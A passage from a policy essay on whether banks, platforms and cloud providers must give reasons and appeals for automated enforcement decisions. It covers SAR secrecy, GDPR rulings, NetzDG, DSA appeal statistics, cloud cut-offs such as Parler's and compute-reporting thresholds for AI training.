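The statement does not cover the last case, but FinCEN dealt with it in 2010. If banks could deny filing a report whenever they had not filed one, customers would know that a refusal to answer meant the bank had filed a report.

The office worker may well guess from the list of deposits that the bank has reported him. The agencies accept this, saying that the facts alone do not reveal a SAR, even if a reasonable person who knows the filing rules could deduce one from them. Without that assurance, almost any useful explanation would be risky for the bank.

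The agencies also allow banks to discuss the same facts with other banks. In June 2026 FinCEN confirmed that firms may share information on suspicion of fraud alone and keep their immunity from lawsuits. This helps banks stop a fraudster who moves from one to the next, but a mistaken suspicion can also follow an innocent customer who has never had the chance to answer it.

The agencies did not require banks to explain anything, and they wrote that their statement neither changes existing legal requirements nor creates new supervisory expectations. They were interpreting a ban on disclosure, so they could only establish what the ban still allows banks to disclose. A duty to give reasons would require a new rule or a statute, which is what Pratt wants. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting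 that customers "may now be entitled" to a more useful explanation.

Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* (2026) reads the statement more accurately. The law firm notes that banks have no duty to explain and no blanket protection if they say too much, but warns that they can no longer cite SAR confidentiality to an examiner or a plaintiff as the reason for their silence.

This is a real but probably modest change. An employee who reveals a SAR may be committing a crime, while one who says too little usually risks only a complaint. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) describes what banks tell customers when they act on an account as "typically minimalist". The statement lets a bank write that a closure "may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity", and a cautious bank will probably send everyone that sentence, which would not tell the office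 worker which deposits to explain.

### The European remedy

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a bank account would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human review the decision and can contest it.

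Companies can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

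The same test could apply to a bank's money-laundering alerts. The reviewer in the first section's example cleared about nine in ten flagged customers, so the software was not really making the decision. If the reviewer had closed nearly every flagged account, the software would in effect have been making it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

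Neither case was about money laundering, and EU countries may restrict GDPR rights to protect criminal investigations. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 lets banks use AI to decide whether to refuse or end a customer relationship, but a person must play a meaningful part in the decision. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, though not in relation to a suspicion report.

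### Secrecy or reasons

The agencies say that disclosing suspicious activity reports (SARs) could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file them. The first concern is strong while the account is open and the police are still watching it, because a launderer who hears of a report can move the money that day. It is much weaker once the bank has closed the account, because an experienced launderer will guess why, though an innocent customer may not. Police can ask the bank in writing to keep an account open.

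A better argument for secrecy after closure is that giving reasons reveals how the detector works. If the bank told the office worker which rule his deposits had triggered, the next launderer would stay just below its limits. The Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that an explanation could show what different data would have changed the result. That kind of explanation would be especially useful to criminals. A list of the deposits the bank found suspicious would reveal far less, and it would still let an innocent person produce a receipt or a contract.

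Giving customers reasons would also improve the bank's decisions. Its analyst cleared the restaurant in the second section only because the owner had mentioned the cash when opening the account. A similar restaurant whose owner had not thought to mention it would look much more like a launderer, and one question before closure could settle the matter. Some launderers would lie, but the bank can ask for documents. The strongest case is therefore for giving reasons before the bank closes the account, except where the police need the suspicion kept secret. The September statement already allows American banks to do this, but there is no penalty for those that don't.

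## Europe gives users a right to reasons and appeal, 2017 to 2026

American regulators have told banks that they may explain why they closed an account, but have not required them to. In the European Union, online platforms have had to give reasons since February 2024 for nearly every post they remove and every account they suspend, and to hear the user's appeal. Before that, European lawmakers had for several years mostly pressed platforms to remove more content.

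### Germany's deadlines

In 2016 and 2017, investigators working for the German government tested how platforms handled hate speech and banned symbols by reporting 200 pieces of content to each. Facebook removed 39% of them, YouTube 90% and Twitter 1%, according to the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online. Parliament responded in 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million. It applied to platforms with more than two million users and gave them 24 hours to take down illegal content, or seven days in complex cases, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018). The law set no penalty for removing a lawful post, so Keller and other critics expected platforms to remove too much.

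In the platforms' first reports under the NetzDG, covering January to June 2018, YouTube acted on 27.1% of the 214,827 items that users reported and Twitter on 10.8% of 264,818, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* concluded that the law had not led platforms to remove posts without first checking them. The low rates support this conclusion, since a platform that rejects most reports is not removing everything on request. But they do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful. If only a tenth of the items reported to YouTube were illegal, most of those it removed were lawful.

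Facebook's numbers are even harder to use. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it counted only 1,704 reported items in the same six months and about 500 complaints in a later round, which observers blamed on its complicated complaints procedure. Facebook also checked reported posts against its own rules first, and posts it removed for breaking them did not count as removals under the law. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) concluded that the reports did not provide a basis for developing NetzDG or any similar law.

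A later study's evidence of the over-removal that critics feared is weaker than it looks. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted from Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* reports that 99.7% of the deleted German comments in its Facebook sample, and 98.9% in its YouTube sample, were legal. It suggests that the threat of fines made platforms too cautious. But the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted a comment. At least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal in every country they examined, even though Germany's NetzDG was the toughest of the national laws. Platforms also delete a great deal of lawful spam and abuse under their own rules, and would do so without any law.

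### Copyright filters before the EU Court

The EU itself increased the pressure in 2019 with a copyright directive that made platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they made their best efforts to license works and to keep out those that owners had identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down this rule, arguing that it forced platforms to install filters that would block lawful speech. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted that large platforms had no practical alternative to automated filters and that filtering restricts freedom of expression. It still upheld the directive, which also requires lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, to stay available.

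The Court treated that requirement as a limit on the filtering software. A filter that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones violates freedom of expression, and the law may not oblige a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess its legality independently. Users must also be able to complain afterwards, but a complaints procedure does not make up for a filter that blocks lawful uploads. Matching software like Content ID can recognise a song but cannot tell whether it is being parodied, so the ruling in effect confines compulsory blocking to clear copies. Germany applies this through a rule that a clip generally stays online during a dispute if it uses less than half of a film or song, mixes it with other material and lasts no more than 15 seconds.

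### A procedure for private decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies the same concern for procedure to almost everything that platforms remove. If Instagram removes a Belgian woman's photograph of her mastectomy scar because its software has classed the picture as nudity, Instagram still judges the case, but it must follow the Act's procedures.

| Step | What the platform must do | Who decides |
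|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | Let anyone report illegal content and tell them the outcome | The platform |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Tell her what it restricted, the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used software, and how to appeal | The platform |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Accept a free complaint for at least six months, and not decide it by automated means alone | The platform |
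| Outside dispute (Article 21) | Take part in good faith and pay the outside body's fee | A certified body, without binding force |
| Court | Obey the judgment | A judge |

Instagram's software found the picture in this case, so nobody needed to send a notice. Under EU law a host keeps its immunity only if it does not know about illegal content or removes it quickly once it does, and a clear notice gives it that knowledge. A platform that receives one therefore has the same reason to remove too much as an American host that receives a copyright complaint. The Act slightly offsets this incentive by requiring a platform that removes a lawful post to explain its decision, hear a complaint and perhaps pay for an outside review.

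Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023. The Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and national authorities supervise the rest. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of these large services in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

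The ban on fully automated appeals is the Act's main protection against software confirming its own mistakes, but compliance is hard to check from outside. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a January 2026 question about how the Commission enforces the ban. The largest platforms decided about 246,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025, and the Act does not say how long a person must spend on each. The concern that human review may be cursory also arose with banks' reviewers, and it will grow as Meta hands more moderation to language models.

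### What the appeal figures can show

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate seems to have risen since. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's analysis of the platforms' own reports, found that platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes.

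Reversal rates differ widely between services. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided and Google Shopping 90.3%, against 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. A low rate might mean accurate original decisions, unpersuasive complaints or reviewers who rarely change anything. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions on users for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and the platform itself judges which complaints are unfounded.

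As with Content ID disputes, none of these percentages is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 100,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 30,000, or 30% of those appealed. The platform was wrong in 3% of all removals if everyone with a good case appealed, but in 15% if only one in five did.

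The figures can still set a minimum. Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show how in a purely theoretical paper. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number of those that the platform reversed on appeal, and *e* the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures or cases with new evidence. Then

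share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − *e*) × *R* / *D*.

Wrongful removals that were never appealed can only raise the true error rate. In the paper's illustration, a platform that has promised an error rate of no more than 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. It has broken that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error. An outsider can work this out without knowing anything about who appeals.

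TikTok's published figures come close to such a contradiction. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025 and reported about 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, which gives a minimum error rate of about 2.8%. It also reported that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. The difference is a reason to question TikTok's accuracy figure but does not prove it wrong. Some of the complaints concerned earlier decisions, some may have come from people whose notices TikTok had rejected, and the gap would close if about one reversal in eight was not a real admission of error. A regulator could settle these points, but the Act does not require platforms to set an error target in advance and does not define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

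The Commission also reports that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, rather than in response to reports of illegal content. This figure understates how much of the removed material was illegal, because LinkedIn and Pinterest record a post that breaks both the law and their terms as a breach of terms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) finds that Snapchat is the only large platform that regularly marks the overlap, which it reported in 28.9% of its decisions under its own terms. Platforms have good reason to cite their terms, because they then don't have to interpret the criminal law of 27 countries.

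### Two counts of the same decisions

The public database only helps outsiders if it is accurate. The largest platforms record their decisions both there and in reports they must publish every six months. The Commission imposed a common format for those reports from July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports in this format with the database for eight platforms, which had sent it 630 million statements in half a year. The two records should match on the number of decisions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms.

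| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
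| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of these gaps could change a conclusion. If TikTok's database count is correct, the minimum error rate calculated above is 4.2%, not 2.8%. The researchers suggest that platforms may compile the two records through partly separate processes, and suspect that X has a separate team for each. X scored worst of the eight platforms on its database entries and joint best on its report.

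The platforms also describe automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its entries as free of automation, yet reported acting on almost every item the day it was posted, which the researchers consider implausible. YouTube reported that its system for user content catches 0.15% of violations, compared with 94% at TikTok, so the two companies are almost certainly measuring different things.

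The most serious gap concerns account suspensions, which harm users far more than post deletions and are the hardest sanction for researchers to study. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that the database has no field for decisions against accounts, so platforms have to file them under "other" and explain them in free text. More than three-quarters of Meta's entries carry that label.

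### Outside review without binding force

The idea of an outside appeal came partly from a laboratory experiment. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) had volunteers play a game that imitated content moderation, with and without an independent dispute body. Providers made more accurate decisions when the body was present. Its rulings bound the provider, and the complainant paid a noticeable fee, which the provider refunded if it lost.

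The final Act dropped binding rulings because, as *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains, lawmakers feared creating a private court system. Dispute bodies may charge users a small fee, but users choose where to take their case, so a body that charges loses customers to one that does not. All eleven certified bodies are now free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei work with a platform industry group, and free access helps users with little money, but their point about incentives is a good one. A platform that pays either way has a financial reason to reduce the number of disputes but not to win them, while a body earns more by attracting more cases.

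According to the Commission, outside dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases. Volumes have grown since. By Maynard's count, users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of the year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but this does not mean that the same share of their decisions was wrong.

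Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* shows why. The centre, a Dublin-based body that covers six social networks, made more than 10,200 decisions that year. In 72% of them, the platform did not send the disputed content within 30 days, so the centre ruled for the user by default without seeing it. When the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The results by policy, for the cases it could review, were as follows.

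| Policy | Posts removed: cases reviewed | Overturned | Posts left up: cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | 45 | 80% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% | 79 | 37% |
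| Misinformation | 12 | 0% | 310 | 31% |

The hate speech row suggests that platforms remove acceptable posts and leave up unacceptable ones under the same policy. A stricter or looser threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, so only better judgment would reduce both. The percentages also depend on who complains. Campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech cases, choosing posts they believed broke the rules. Several other rows are based on a few dozen cases.

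The system fails most clearly on account suspensions. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 suspension disputes within its remit, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions in those cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead, and some argued that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeated violations. Without the content, the centre gives the user a favourable but non-binding ruling, and the account stays closed. A European in the position of Mark, the San Francisco father, would not get even that, because the centre does not accept cases about child abuse material.

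The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that these bodies cannot impose a settlement, so the outcome depends on the company. In 2025, TikTok ended up handling the content as the Berlin body User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, which two User Rights staff members helped write. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta.

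An external study for the European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but needs clearer rules on which decisions users can contest, how platforms share information and tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, what fees apply, and whether platforms carry out the rulings.

### Does the Act legitimise private censorship?

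American critics have repeatedly attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship. A more careful version of the charge is that the Act legitimizes private censorship. A platform can ban a lawful opinion in its terms, remove a post that expresses it, send the author a statement of reasons and have an outside body confirm that the post broke the terms. Appeals Centre Europe tests decisions against the platform's own policies, including any human rights exceptions in them, so it will seldom find that a rule should not exist. The French publication Electron Libre argues that the Commission's data mainly show that automated moderation has become stricter since the Act took effect. The rise in appeals fits that reading, but it would also occur if platforms had only made it easier to complain.

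The Commission responds that the Act helps people get lawful posts back. A spokesperson called it "the opposite of censorship", citing the 35% of challenges to TikTok and Meta removals that succeeded in the second half of 2024, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. Before the Act, complaints about bans often went unheard, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. But many platforms already ran appeals voluntarily and would have reversed some of those 50 million decisions without the law. The Commission has not published the comparison with earlier years that would show how many.

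The Act's defenders still have the stronger argument about individual posts. Platforms enforced their own terms long before 2024, and repealing the Act would leave those terms in place while removing users' right to reasons and an appeal. The critics have a better case on illegal content, because the Act keeps the threat of liability, which gives the state influence over what platforms remove. Making outside rulings binding would help users whom Meta ignores, but it would also give the power of a court to bodies that are paid per case. A less drastic remedy would be to fine platforms that withhold the disputed content from these bodies, since the Act already requires platforms to cooperate in good faith.

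So far the Commission has used its powers on the earlier steps. On 30 November 2026 it made binding Meta's promises to simplify reporting and internal appeals on Facebook and Instagram, and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), objects that the promises don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. Germany's national regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025, and poor explanations for suspensions were among the main subjects, according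 to heise online's *DSA Report*.

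## Cloud providers as enforcers, 2021 to 2026

Under the Digital Services Act, a cloud provider in the European Union must give reasons when it cuts a customer off over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Only users of online platforms have the right to an internal appeal and an outside review. American law generally requires neither reasons nor an appeal, so customers in the United States depend on their contracts.

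### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules, using data they mostly hold already. Providers need to know whom to bill and for how much, and they measure how heavily their chips are used in order to run their data centres. From those measurements they can probably tell what kind of job a large customer is running. Training a big model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data with one another. A finished model that answers users' questions sends more of its traffic outside the data centre, and its load varies with the time of day.

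| Question about a customer | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is it? | Partly, from account details, payment and network addresses; a shell company can hide the owner |
| How much computing has it used? | Yes, from billing records |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Probably, from chip use and network traffic |
| What data is it training on? | Not without access to its code and data |
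| Did it run a required safety test? | Not without access to its code and data |

Providers avoid inspecting customers' content partly because businesses would not store their secrets with a company that read them. Many customers also encrypt their data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the chip, will eventually let a customer prove facts about a computing job without revealing the rest of it, but they say this needs more research. Until then, a provider that wants to enforce a rule about content usually has to learn of a violation from someone else.

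### Three customers cut off

Amazon could read the evidence against Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, because the posts were public. According to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Amazon had told Parler several times that users' posts broke its acceptable use policy. Parler did not deny this but said it was working on the problem. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon announced that it would suspend Parler's account the following night.

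Parler sued for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business, and asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to order Amazon to restore the service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* relied partly on the contract, which allowed Amazon to suspend or end the service immediately if Parler was in breach. Rothstein also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host "abusive, violent content", as quoted in *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

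The lawsuit could continue, but by then Parler had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*. It did not return properly until mid-February, with a new host. Unlike deleting a post, suspending a platform's hosting silences everyone on it, and most owners of the 15 million accounts Parler claimed had presumably threatened nobody. Suspension also takes away the servers the platform needs to keep operating while it argues its case. Amazon had a good case on the merits, and its earlier warnings count in its favour, but a day is far too short for a company of Parler's size to move to another host.

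Microsoft's case concerned data it could not read. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services after the review found preliminary evidence supporting the reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

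Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had not looked at the customer's content. It had relied on its own business records, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft already had these records but learned what they meant only through journalists with inside sources.

Microsoft gave better notice than Parler had received, and said that it had reviewed the decision with the defence ministry, as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. The cutoff probably had less effect than Parler's. The military unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the extract in BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to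 operate mass surveillance system*. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other products. The military had little need for a right of appeal because it had a large budget and could switch to a competitor.

The chip supplier Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is itself a cloud provider. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nobody has published any notice Megaspeed may have received, and a supplier is normally free to refuse a customer.

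No court had ruled on the suspicion when Nvidia acted. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the request for records prompted the ban. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, so a private list seems to have served in place of government restrictions for some time. Nvidia was also an awkward enforcer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to an executive who used to run Megaspeed.

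### Washington's attempts to enlist providers

The American government first tried to treat cloud providers somewhat like banks, with identity checks and reports. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so that investigators could trace hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added reporting of large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify and document their foreign customers' identities, and to report any who trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

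The proposal left the commerce secretary to define "large" later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports, but his own earlier order on identity checks remained in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and the department appears not to have issued a final version since.

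The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in another country. The House has passed a bill by Republican congressman Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that two other members introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would be a much weaker tool than a suspicious activity report, because providers would have no legal duty to report.

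The administration acted without waiting for Congress, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and centres that already had them were given 90 days to get one. Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

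In practice the rule makes data centres check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a centre that suspects a customer has a Chinese parent company cannot safely ignore that suspicion. A centre that turns away a doubtful customer loses a contract, but it could lose access to the chips if it serves that customer. Hamdani's argument about over-enforcement implies that centres will refuse some customers who have no Chinese owner. The published summary of the rule describes no remedy for a company that a data centre has wrongly classed as Chinese.

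The rule works through the export of chips, so it does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered.

### A regulator's eyes and hands

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to take on four roles that go beyond checking identities. As securers, providers would protect models from theft, which they largely do already. As record keepers, they would keep data on how much computing each customer used and give it to a regulator when the law required. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims, for instance by comparing the computing a developer reported for a training run with the amount it was billed for. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

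The case for the scheme is that frontier models, the most capable ones, need a great deal of computing, and few companies sell that much. Only customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would be scrutinized, so the privacy of ordinary users would barely be affected. There would also be fewer false accusations than when a bank's detector searches millions of customers for a few launderers, because if only 50 companies passed the threshold, a regulator could telephone all of them.

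Which training runs get reported then depends on the threshold. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips rented from one provider. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹, and training takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the law requires each provider to report any customer that passes 10²⁶ operations, that provider will see the whole run and report it.

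The developer can avoid this by training for 23 days with one provider, saving the partly trained model, and continuing training with the next.

| Plan | Operations at each provider | Days at each | Reported at 10²⁶? | Reported at 3 × 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 69 | Yes | Yes |
| Three in turn | 4 × 10²⁵ | 23 | No | Yes |
| Five in turn | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 14 | No | No |

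Heim and colleagues note that training a large model currently requires chips in one place, which makes it hard to use several providers at once. Using them one after another avoids that difficulty. The whole run costs about $67 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the cost of copying files between providers is trivial by comparison. The main obstacle is finding several providers with 20,000 chips to spare.

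Bank customers who split their deposits to avoid a report do the same thing, and the remedies are similar. A lower threshold catches the three-provider plan but also more ordinary work. A better solution is for every provider to report smaller runs to one register, which adds up each customer's total. The register must record who really owns each customer, since a developer could rent through three shell companies. Providers abroad must also take part, and Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

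The November rule avoids part of this problem by limiting how much computing power a centre provides at once, rather than how many operations a customer performs in total. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need about five years for the run, and changing providers would not shorten it. The developer would have to rent from 27 centres at once and connect them. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as a unified whole. Separate owners may not know that their centres are linked in this way, and the licence requirement depends on what they know.

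### Are cloud providers like banks?

Heim and colleagues compare their scheme with the customer checks that banks make, and point out that far fewer providers can host frontier AI than there are banks. This weakens Kraakman's objection to gatekeepers, that a wrongdoer can go elsewhere, because a developer that needs 20,000 chips has few places to go. It also means a developer that providers cut off by mistake might have no way to continue.

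The comparison fails because these cloud providers are not independent of the AI developers they would check. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have funded Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recognise the problem and insist that a company must not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". That would settle who is covered, but a provider would still be checking its own laboratory or a company whose success it profits from.

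The first section's calculation gives an idea of the size of this conflict. A provider does better financially to cut off a customer once the probability of a violation exceeds *L* / (*F* + *L*), where *F* is the expected fine and *L* is the profit lost if the customer is innocent. With a $10 million fine, the threshold is about 0.01% for a start-up that brings in $1,000 and 99% for an AI developer that brings in $1 billion. The scheme is meant for the largest customers, which providers have the most reason to leave alone. TD Bank saved much less than $1 billion by neglecting its monitoring.

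Banks also have examiners who test their monitoring and can fine them. Britain began to supervise large cloud providers directly in July 2026, but it did so to keep the financial system resilient, because much of that system's technology runs on them, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). Checking whether a provider can survive an outage does not show regulators whether it reports its most valuable customers.

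Cloud providers' conflict of interest matters much less for record-keeping than for enforcement. Reporting a customer's total computing use takes little judgment, and an auditor can check the figure against invoices and electricity use, even for the provider's own laboratory. Deciding whether a developer has broken a safety rule requires evidence about the model that the provider normally cannot see, and the provider may have reason to be lenient with partners or harsh with their rivals. It would be sensible for providers to report computing use and for a public regulator to decide whether a developer has broken the rules, with the power to order a cut-off after hearing the developer's case.

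## AI agents take over bank investigations, 2022 to 2026

Unlike cloud providers, which usually cannot see what their customers are doing, banks see almost every payment. A Dutch dispute tested how far a bank could rely on software to interpret those payments. The online bank bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile", for example a person aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and keeps no more than €10,000 in the account. It used AI to help derive the profile from customer data and monitored transactions on that basis. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, objected that AML law required bunq to find out what each customer wanted the account for, and in 2019 it ordered the bank to change its methods.

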